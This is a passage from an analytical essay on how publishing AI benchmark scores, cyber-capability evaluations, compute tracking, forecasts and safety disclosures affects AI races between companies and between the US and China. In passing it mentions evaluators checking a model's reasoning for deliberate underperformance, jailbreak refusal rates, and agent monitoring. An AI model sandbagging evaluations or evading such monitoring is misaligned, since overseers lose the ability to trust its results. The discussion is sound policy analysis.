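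### What a result tells a rival

A rival may learn from a published result that something is possible. In Bimpikis and colleagues' model, such news encourages a laggard who had doubted that anyone could reach the goal, so publishing could lead competitors to speed up or new ones to join. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network built by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 showed similar abilities the same month. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4% of AISI's hardest hacking tasks, against 68.6% for Mythos, and completed The Last Ones in two of ten attempts. Training a model takes months, so GPT-5.5 is very unlikely to have been a response to Mythos. AISI concluded, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber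 evaluation*, that the recent gains were not limited to one family of models. If several developers are using similar methods, the others probably learn little from one developer's success that they did not already expect.

A result may also show who is ahead and by how much. Competitors in the race models use this information to decide how much safety to give up, and a small gap gives them a reason to skip tests. A government might use it to decide whether to sabotage a project that is about to take a large lead. Foreign governments do follow what AI systems can do. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help attackers find and exploit software flaws.

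Occasionally a result also shows how the developer achieved it, which helps a rival close the gap. When DeepSeek released R1, it published a description of its training method along with the model's weights. Even if a developer publishes no method, a rival can learn from its model by "distillation", which Chris McGuire describes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition* as asking a model hundreds of thousands or millions of questions and training another model on the answers. A leaderboard shows rivals which model is most worth copying, even though it reveals no methods.

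### Leaderboards, danger tests and safeguard tests

Leaderboards rank AI systems by general ability, often by combining many tests into one score. They are useful to customers and investors, and they give companies a public contest to win. They fit the models of AI races best of the three types of published result, because everyone can see everyone else's position.

Tests for dangerous abilities are meant to show what a model could do if nothing restrained it. AISI's cyber tests, for example, measure whether a model could break into a network, so the testers usually switch off the safeguards that would make it refuse. The results can help network defenders prepare and help regulators decide which models need extra protection. But rivals can still use them to see which models are ahead, and a foreign government can treat them as evidence of a weapon.

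Safeguard tests measure how well a model resists misuse. OpenAI reported that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A rival can learn little from this figure about who is winning. Publishing it might even reduce the pressure to race, since a competitor that knows the leader is careful has less to fear from losing. But the figure may look more reassuring than it should. If an attacker could make 20 independent attempts of this kind, each with an 8.5% chance of success, there would be an 83% chance that at least one would succeed, though in practice the company might notice and block the account first. OpenAI also chose the attempts, so its refusal rate would not be comparable with another developer's unless both used the same set.

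### How close the race is

Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares three leading models on an index run by the research organisation Epoch AI. GPT-6 Astra scored 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) cites an Epoch estimate that eight points on this index correspond to about four months of progress. By that estimate, Astra's two-point lead over Fable 5.1 corresponds to about one month of progress.

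Even the ranking is uncertain. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put Fable 5.1 at 166, level with Google's Gemini 4 Argon, so two published scores for Fable 5.1 differed by as much as Astra's lead over it. The leader also depends on the subject. Astra set a record in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), also in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic took the overall lead in November, when Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174.

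METR's time horizons offer another way to measure a lead. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) defined a model's horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's latest update, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warns that progress is getting harder to measure. METR's original chart showed horizons doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If two models have horizons of *h*₁ and *h*₂, the lead in months is then

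4 × log₂(*h*₁/*h*₂).

A model with a horizon of 12 hours would be about a month ahead of one with a horizon of 10 hours.

This conversion depends on the accuracy of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated them to allow for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to almost five months of progress. Since such an error would affect every model, it matters more for predicting when AI will reach a certain level than for judging who is ahead.

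Comparing the sizes of improvements is harder still. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that increasing a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) objects more broadly that no existing scale has units that always represent the same amount of ability.

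Measuring the lag in time avoids much of this difficulty, because it requires only that a higher score means a better model. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counts the days from when a public proprietary model first reached an open-weight model's score to when the open-weight model became available to download. Most of the leading open-weight models are Chinese. DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and its successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind in November.

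Chinese models are further behind in hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the lag at four to seven months in mid-2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a similar lag for GLM-5.3, a later Chinese model.

| Trailing model | Ability measured | Lag behind the best public closed models |
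|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1, behind GPT-6 Astra | General | About 1 month |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, at release | General | 64 days |
| Kimi K3, at release | General | 95 days |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

A model's lag is smallest on the day it comes out, which is also when it gets the most attention. The lag then grows by one day every day until either side releases something new. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If a developer released a model every three months and each was 64 days behind at first, the average lag would be about 109 days. News stories written at each launch would report the 64-day lag, making the race look much closer than it usually was.

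The companies in the United States are therefore close, publicly ranked rivals, and the order changes often. The United States and China are further apart, though probably not far enough for the leader to feel safe. If full precautions take six months, a one-month lead between companies is a gap of 0.17 in the race models, and a three-month lead between countries is a gap of 0.5. But the wider gap may not bring more caution. In the 2013 model, the leader's safety level is the gap divided by enmity, so the leading company has a safety level of 0.83 if enmity between the companies is 0.2, while the leading country has only 0.5 if enmity between the countries is 1. These enmity values are invented for illustration, but a leaderboard cannot by itself identify the more dangerous race, because it does not measure enmity.

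The two countries may also have different goals. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* argues that shortages and government policy have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. A Chinese company that cares mostly about cheap, widely used AI has less reason to cut corners for a few points on an American index.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek R1

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Google already had a similar system but had not released it widely. In December the New York Times reported that Google's managers had declared a "code red". In January 2023 it described internal slides in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the level of risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to speed up reviews by the staff who checked whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, on 6 February. Bloomberg later reported that the head of Google's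 AI governance group had overruled a risk evaluation that found Bard was not ready. She said senior leaders had considered the risks and approved a limited, experimental launch.

This is fairly good evidence that a rival's visible success made Google hurry and lower its standards. But the success was a product that millions of people were using, and Google already knew that the technology worked. It learned from the product's success how much people wanted a chatbot and how directly one might threaten its search business. Keeping test scores secret would not have hidden either fact.

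DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, and a week later technology shares fell sharply. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the new competitor invigorating and said that his company would "pull up some releases". OpenAI may have moved other products forward, but its release of o3-mini on 31 January is not evidence of a rush, because the company had said in December that it planned to release the model around the end of January.

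The alarm was also out of proportion to R1's position, which by Raschka's later measure was more than four months behind. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. The model mattered more because DeepSeek appeared to have come close to the American companies with much less money. This indicated how quickly others could follow, which a ranking of current models would not have shown.

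### Kimi K3 and the government test

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and claimed that the model's performance was comparable to that of the best American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable. Six days later, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported that the American lead seemed to have shrunk from months to weeks. Washington was debating how tightly to control access to American models, whether to restrict Chinese open-weight models at home and how to promote American AI abroad.

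On 23 July the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published a joint assessment with AISI, which reported that Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking (CAISI, 2026). In The Last Ones, which has 32 steps, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. The testers also gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. It never took full control of the target, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. McGuire took the assessment to mean that Kimi K3 was about six months behind at hacking.

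The test probably corrected an exaggerated impression, but only in part. It covered only hacking, while Moonshot's claim was about overall performance, where Raschka's measure puts Kimi K3 about three months behind. The testers called their results preliminary. They could run only some of their usual tests, and they based their overall cyber score for Kimi K3 on a single benchmark. Two of their findings were also worrying. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks, and it completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, only three months after Mythos first did so. One success in ten is compatible with a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, whose department includes CAISI, publicly emphasised the American lead.

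This case somewhat resembles the missile gap, in which a rival's boasts and frightening forecasts went largely unchallenged for years. But here two governments were able to test the rival's product within a week because Moonshot offered the model to the public. American analysts in 1960 had no way to examine a Soviet missile. A claim about an unreleased model would be harder to check.

There is little evidence of how rivals responded. Kimi K3 ranked third on one leaderboard in July but ninth by mid-September, after Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models. Some of those companies may have hurried, but much of the work must have begun before July, and nothing public shows that any of them cut testing in response. Mozilla reports that a major American laboratory resumed publishing open weights over the summer, which may have been a reaction to Chinese competition but could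 also be explained by customer demand.

The US government considered banning Chinese models. Twenty-five companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google, signed an open letter against "premature restrictions" on open weights, and according to Mozilla, the government had decided against a ban by September. The joint assessment may have helped by making Kimi K3 look less threatening, but the companies' lobbying is at least as likely an explanation. McGuire wanted to cut Chinese developers off from American computing power, even though he thought the United States was still ahead. He expected China to keep the gap to six to eight months only by relying on American technology, so knowing the size of the gap did not make him want to compete less.

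### What companies leave out

Public scores describe only the models a company has chosen to release. Suppose company A releases a model one month before company B releases an equally good one. If A released its model two months after finishing it and B took five months, B finished two months earlier than A, but anyone reading the leaderboard would think A was ahead. Raschka likewise notes that laboratories' private models may have reached the scores he compares before the public models did.

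Outside evaluators can see some of these models, but the companies may restrict what the evaluators publish. METR's assessment of Anthropic was heavily redacted, but METR kept the right to tell readers when redactions had affected important findings, even if it couldn't reveal the missing evidence.

Redaction did not stop readers from making inferences. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, examined METR's chart of unreleased models, in which the models had neutral names such as "Model 2". Two shared dates with public models, so dprkay guessed that they were different versions of the same underlying models, about three weeks of progress apart. Another scored so well that it was probably from the Mythos family. An American or Chinese competitor with experienced researchers could presumably infer more.

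The headline result also changed expectations quickly. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, but it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Within five days, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) had moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expected AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027. Previously, even the forecaster who expected the fastest progress had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. If developers reacted in the same way, a single heavily redacted report could make them all expect the race to end much sooner.

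Coverage can give a misleading impression of even a fully published result, as happened with Zero Energy, AISI's hardest hacking test. The test simulates a company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models had broken into the network in every completed run. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) takes its headline from the fastest run, which cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, so someone who saw only the headline would think the attack was about three times as fast as it usually was. The testers had also switched off the models' safeguards, and the test had a configuration error. The result was still a large advance, since the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

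Irregular, another outside tester, reached a less alarming conclusion. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (2026) found that the model could threaten real systems but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two results may be consistent, because the testers used different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". A company could quote Irregular to reassure the public, or AISI to impress investors or worry a rival.

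Some disclosures would make AI look less advanced. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared estimates based on public benchmarks with data from OpenAI and Google about their own use of AI. The public estimates of the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. METR's November update also made AI look less advanced. Staff found that none of the evaluations designed by AI models were useful, according to Newsroom America. A rival that saw only the coding scores could easily overestimate how close the leader was to automating its own research.

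A developer could also make a model look weaker than it is, perhaps to avoid regulation or hide a lead. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, METR asked the company to complete a checklist about the test conditions and used AI to search the model's reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance. The answers increased METR's confidence in the results, according to its *Progress Report* (2025). METR still had to trust OpenAI to answer truthfully, and a rival government would be less willing to do that.

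### When a dangerous result leads to caution

On 7 August 2026, three weeks after Kimi K3 appeared, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its unreleased model Astra. By OpenAI's definition, a model with these abilities could carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets without human help. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) says the company reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of internal tests. OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, limited the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky actions. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model.

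In this case, a test clearly made a company under competitive pressure more careful. But the private result prompted this caution, and OpenAI might have taken the same steps without announcing them. Publication probably made those steps harder to abandon quietly. It also revealed to competitors that OpenAI had a model this strong, which might have encouraged them to hurry.

The pause was short, and by late September OpenAI had released Astra as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI (2026) described as its first model to reach the critical level. The company had used some of the time to improve safeguards, including the refusals that its published tests measured. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have paused longer if Anthropic and Google had been further behind.

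Network defenders can respond to a dangerous result without falling behind in the race. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 prompted warnings in several countries, and after the Zero Energy result Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told organisations to reassess their defences. AISI treats the lag between closed and open-weight models as time to prepare, because nobody can monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. If open models follow in four months, a six-week delay in publishing a result uses up more than a third of that time. AISI published its findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December, 18 days after it finished testing.

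## Tracking chips, data centres and training compute

Unlike test results, which describe models that developers have already trained, data on compute indicate what they might be able to train next. Training takes many specialised chips, and the data centres that house them are hard to hide. Outsiders can usually estimate the capacity of a large data centre to within a factor of about two, and can often watch it grow for months before it opens. But they can't see what its owner does with it. In December 2026 Anthropic also revealed that it had trained some of the world's best models with less compute than outsiders had assumed. So although compute data are a good guide to the computing resources of a country or company, they are a poor guide to who is ahead.

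### Counting chips and buildings

The broadest counts of AI computing power start from chip sales. According to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, the world's AI chips in January 2026 were together as powerful as more than 15 million Nvidia H100s, an older chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power. Exact sales figures are often secret, so the count relies on financial reports and analysts' estimates.

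Some governments publish their own totals. *China's AI compute centers* (Tao, 2025) reports that China announced 788 exaflops by June 2025. That is 788 × 10¹⁸ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, or roughly what 800,000 H100s can do. Such a total doesn't show how many of the chips are idle, or how many work together in one place. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) found that independent published estimates of China's data-centre capacity differed by a factor of 15. Its own building-by-building count came to more than 24 gigawatts, against 56 for the United States.

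Counts of individual sites rely on satellite images, building permits and company statements. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how to recognise an AI data centre from above: it has rows of large fans to remove heat, a line of backup generators, and an electrical substation nearby. The cooling equipment also gives away the size of the site, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch estimates the power available to the computers, called IT power, as

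IT power = capacity of each cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from other equipment. Dividing by the power that each chip and its supporting hardware need gives the number of chips. If nobody has disclosed the type of chip, Epoch infers it from what the owner was buying about three months before the building opened.

At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure in a permit. Epoch thinks about 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. The worst errors come from misidentifying equipment. Epoch once calculated an impossible 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin because it had mistaken one kind of cooler for another. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips with no obvious fans outside. The database covered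 only about 46% of the world's AI compute in December 2026 (plausible range 30% to 79%), and sites under 100 megawatts are the easiest to miss.

### From chips to training operations

Developers and regulators measure a training run by the total number of arithmetic operations it takes. Satellite images don't show that number, but an outsider can estimate how many operations a site could perform.

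In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied one of China's largest AI sites, in Inner Mongolia. They counted cooling units on four buildings and looked for signs of use, such as water vapour above a tower and the coloured blur of moving fans. They inferred from Huawei's sales that about 113,000 of its Ascend chips were running, equivalent to 81,000 H100s. Their 90% confidence interval was 36,000 to 141,000.

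The number of operations in a training run is then

*C* = *N* × *F* × *u* × *t*,

where *N* is the number of H100-equivalents, *F* is the peak speed of one H100 (1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers), *u* is the fraction of that speed that the run achieves, and *t* is its length in seconds. The chip counts in the table are Cottier and Bye's, while the values of *u* and *t* are assumptions.

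| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 36,000 | 81,000 | 141,000 |
| Fraction of peak speed | 20% | 30% | 40% |
| Length of run | 60 days | 90 days | 120 days |
| Training operations | 7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁷ |

The highest and lowest estimates differ by a factor of 16, but the three quantities are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent and each range is a 90% interval, the combined interval is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 7.4 × 10²⁶. A run that used 16-bit numbers, which older chips process at about half the speed, would halve every estimate.

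The calculation assumes that Huawei devotes the whole site to one run, and this is the largest uncertainty, though the table doesn't include it. If Huawei used a fifth of the chips and rented out the rest, the central estimate would drop to 7.5 × 10²⁵. Epoch notes that a data centre's users, and their shares of it, are often secret. The estimate is therefore of the site's capacity, which may be very different from what anyone has used it for.

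### What compute reveals about rank

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to recent capability gains. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute had typically been too high. According to Willison (2025), Anthropic had corrected a similar overestimate in March 2025, when it told a writer that Claude Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10²⁶-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

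Under the central assumptions above, the whole Horinger site could perform 10²⁶ operations in 24 days. About 22,000 H100-equivalents could do the same work in 90 days. Based on the figures in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, this would take about 45 megawatts with Huawei's chips, and less with Nvidia's, which are more efficient. Trackers could miss a site of that size.

A count of operations also goes out of date. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects estimates that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three or four each year. At a factor of three, a result that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 10²⁵ in two years. A rival with better methods can therefore lead with fewer chips, and overhead images won't show its advantage. Monitoring construction sites would not have revealed the jump described in 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*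 (2026), a Chinese news report on Kaplan's article: an unreleased Anthropic model scored 175.8 in August on the company's version of the Epoch index, and another scored 186.3 in November.

There is still a good case that compute limits who can compete. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, since developers also need it for experiments, generating training data and reinforcement learning. SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre, has about 14 times the capacity of Horinger. It could carry out about 50 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once, while Horinger could carry out fewer than four. A developer with more compute can try many more ideas, and some ideas work well only at a large scale. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a made-up example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in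 a small run and fourfold in one 100,000 times larger.

Developers also spend as if compute matters. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

These two views are compatible if compute mostly determines how fast a developer can improve and is only loosely related to how good its current model is. Comparing the United States and China supports this. Tao cites estimates from 2025 that the United States had about five times as much AI compute as China. If algorithms improve threefold each year, having a fifth of the compute is equivalent to being about 18 months behind. Yet the best Chinese models have recently come out only two or three months behind the best American ones in general ability. Chinese developers can narrow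 the gap by using published research, copying a leading model's answers or renting chips abroad, and a count of chips in China would not reflect any of these.

Kaplan's disclosure may also have encouraged laggards, because a developer with 20,000 chips now knows that it doesn't need 200,000 for a single frontier run. The figures were available in Chinese by the next morning. But Kaplan did not reveal the algorithms that made such small runs possible, so laggards learned that better methods exist but not what they are.

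### Legal thresholds

Some laws use training compute as the test of whether a model is powerful enough to regulate. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Most Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it, but Anthropic would still be covered if even one of its models were above it. 凤凰网 reports that since June 2026 Anthropic has wanted the threshold for large developers lowered to 10²⁵, the figure the European Union chose in its 2024 AI Act.

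David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a lower threshold would impose costs on smaller developers and help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) says he put leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations. Kaplan's article, published four days after he spoke, implies that most of Anthropic's 2026 models used at most a tenth of that compute. His point about cost is stronger. At an assumed $2 an hour for each H100, a run of 10²⁵ operations costs about $9 million, which many companies could afford. But a revenue cutoff, which both state laws use for their heaviest duties, can exempt small companies without raising the compute threshold.

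International agreements face a harder problem, because a state may want to hide its training run. In the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called Kaplan's figures "really bad news" for plans that rely on verifying compute, since a secret project could be smaller than the plans' designers had assumed. Vladimir Nesov, who had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4 models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, replied that a claim about "most" models leaves room for the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. If the dangerous abilities appear only in those, monitors would still have a large training run to look for. But each improvement in algorithms reduces the compute needed, so a treaty with a fixed threshold would gradually stop covering the models it was meant to control.

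### Export controls and chip location

The United States tracks some chips to keep them from China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to chips that Chinese companies use remotely by renting time in data centres abroad. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from getting round existing limits through third countries.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule, which took effect on 19 November. Exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. They also need one to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil or Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. This second requirement does not apply to buyers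 with American headquarters if the exporter reports the transaction.

Licences and reports show the government who bought a chip and where it was supposed to go, but they don't prove that it stayed there. EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) reports that House Democrats were asking for records on whether officials had mishandled an investigation into diverted chips in Singapore. A legal buyer can also use its chips in ways the seller didn't expect. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses compute unless cloud providers have to identify their customers.

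A chip could help to prove its location. A trusted server would send it a coded question and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds must be within about 1,000 kilometres. Someone could delay a reply to make the chip look further away, but could not make it look closer. In the Chip Security Act of 2025, members of Congress proposed requiring location checks for exported chips. Such a check could show that a chip was still in Malaysia, for example, without revealing which building it was in, so the result would be of little use to someone planning an attack.

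Export records inform only the government that collects them. If the United States and China exchanged national totals instead, each would have to check the other's figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* proposes satellite images as one way to verify future agreements. The images can be taken without the observed country's cooperation, but they would not reveal unused chips stored in a warehouse.

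### What rivals could do with the data

Hardware totals can show that a rival is far behind. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to produce about 25 times less compute than Nvidia. In the race models, a leader that learns this has more room for safety work, but it may not use that room for safety. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treats the shortage as a reason to keep export controls, because selling China three million H200 chips in 2026 would give it more compute than it could make for itself until at least 2028. An H200 has the same peak speed as an H100, so the sale would equal a fifth of the world's total at the start of 2026. A change in trade policy could therefore close much of the gap years sooner than China's own factories could.

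Data centres take so long to build that a rival can see a large expansion coming. Epoch projects that Horinger will grow from 81,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028. This warning gives a worried government more than a year to ask questions or negotiate, and makes a new site less likely to cause a panic like the one after Sputnik. The government can also use the time to order more chips of its own.

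This could become a spending contest, in which each side buys chips because it can see the other buying them. Anthropic's spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold (You). Either such a contest or fast growth in customer numbers would produce figures like these. Extra chips shorten the time before the next advance, and a company that has borrowed billions to buy them may find it harder to pause.

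The harm from disclosure depends partly on how detailed it is. Governments and companies could publish only totals, publish figures for each site, or let someone monitor the work chips are doing.

| | Totals | Figures for each site | Live monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shows a large gap in hardware | Roughly | More precisely | Precisely |
| Warns of a build-up | Late, unless totals include orders | Early, from construction | When new chips start work |
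| Shows what the chips are doing | No | No | Yes |
| Could start a spending contest | Yes | Yes | Yes, and could make rivals hurry when a run begins |
| Helps an attacker | Little | With location and power supply | With timing |

Published site data may be most useful to saboteurs without satellites of their own, especially if it names the customer. Publishing regional totals instead would give the public almost the same warning of a build-up without identifying particular substations.

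Live monitoring is the only one of the three that could distinguish a dangerous training run from a chatbot serving customers. It is also the most provocative if a rival sees the results directly, since the start of a very large run suggests when the next model will be ready. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a compromise in which each company would log the chip-hours, user, model and purpose of every job, auditors would check the logs, and the public would see only how the company divided its compute. In their example, capabilities research takes 66% of compute at a company that is racing and 20% at one that has agreed to slow down. Anthropic already publishes such a breakdown and plans to let outside evaluators monitor it.

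Dean and Larsen think that logs alone would be too easy to falsify, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of a company's total compute, the error matters little when judging whether the company has slowed down. But for a company with as much compute as Colossus 2, 6% would be about 68,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a hidden training run of 10²⁶ operations every month.

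## Disclosing timelines, safety practices and incidents

Developers also disclose when they expect their next advance, how carefully they test their models, and what has gone wrong. A forecast can make a small lead seem more valuable, but there is little evidence that published forecasts alone have made anyone hurry. A promise to be careful may reassure a rival, or show the rival when to overtake. American rules keep much of the most sensitive safety information confidential, which gives rivals less to exploit but also less reason to trust each other.

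### Forecasts as deadlines

If competitors expect a sudden breakthrough to decide the race, giving up safety for even a small lead looks worthwhile. How soon they expect it also matters. Suppose a company is three months behind but improves 10% faster than the leader, so it will catch up in 30 months. If everyone expects the breakthrough in four years, the company can run every safety test and still catch up in time. If they expect it in one year, the company will still be almost two months behind when it arrives, and skipping tests may look like its only chance of catching up.

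A government considering a preventive attack faces a similar deadline. In the earlier example, the watching state attacked once it thought the rival had more than about a 3% chance of succeeding within a month. If it gives the rival a 50% chance of succeeding within three years, and the chance is the same each month, that is 1.9% a month. If a new forecast shortens the three years to one, the monthly chance rises to 5.6% and the state would attack, although nothing about the rival's project had changed. A credible forecast of slow progress would have the opposite effect.

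Some AI companies have publicly forecast very short timelines. In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners in late 2026 or early 2027. In the same submission it asked for stronger export controls and 50 gigawatts of new power for AI by 2027. In October 2025 Sam Altman announced that OpenAI aimed to have an automated research intern by September 2026 and a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. He said OpenAI might completely fail to meet these goals, but that being open about them was in the public interest. Such forecasts help companies attract money and political support, so a rival has reason to discount them. Independent forecasters such as Lifland and colleagues, who expect automated researchers in 2027, have less to gain from predicting short timelines.

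At least one senior official has read a forecast of this kind. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario Lifland helped write, in which a race between the United States and China leads to human extinction in one of two endings. In the same interview, he worried that if the United States paused for safety, Americans might end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." (quoted in Arbel and Tokson, *The AI Race Isn't Real*, 2026). But the scenario can't have been the source of his view, because he had already dismissed "hand-wringing about safety" in a speech in February, before it came out.

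Other officials have acted on the idea of a race without citing any date. Soon after taking office, President Trump cancelled an order that required companies to report basic safety information to the government. His administration's AI Action Plan described a race for "global dominance". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said of military AI that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Alignment is how well an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. In the race models, such a statement would signal high enmity, and a rival that heard it would expect the United States to cut corners.

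Arbel and Tokson argue that believing in a race can start one, because each country's spending looks threatening to the other. They think the belief is mistaken, since AI has no finish line and ideas spread too quickly for anyone to keep a lead. One of their examples also suggests that rivals respond more to demonstrations than to predictions. Researchers had long speculated that giving a model more time to reason would make it more capable. Arbel and Tokson say competitors redirected their work only after OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and showed that this worked. DeepSeek released R1 four months later, but it had published a preview just two months after o1, so some of the work may have begun before o1 came out.

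If there is no finish line, a forecast of rapid progress should be less alarming. The main objection is that self-improving AI might turn a small lead into a permanent one. Arbel and Tokson doubt this because technologies usually bring diminishing returns, and chips and electricity would limit growth. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed shows that AI can speed up AI research, but not that the gains will keep compounding.

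A forecast could also be a reason to stop racing. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Such a promise would work only if companies shared their timelines and believed each other's. OpenAI could also avoid keeping the promise by doubting the rival's forecast or deciding that the rival wasn't careful enough.

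### Seeing how careful a rival is

In the 2013 model, competitors' capability is already fixed when they choose how much safety to keep, so a competitor that learns a rival's capability learns how hard it must compete. Safety is still a choice at that point, so if competitors can see each other's level of safety, each can promise to be careful for as long as the other is.

Suppose two equally capable rivals, with enmity *e*, both take full precautions. Each wins half the time, so its expected payoff is 1 − *e*/2. If one secretly skips a single test, it wins for certain with almost no extra danger, for a payoff of nearly 1. But suppose there is a chance *d* that the other notices in time, after which both abandon all precautions and expect nothing. Cheating is then worth about 1 − *d*, so the promise holds if

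*d* ≥ *e*/2.

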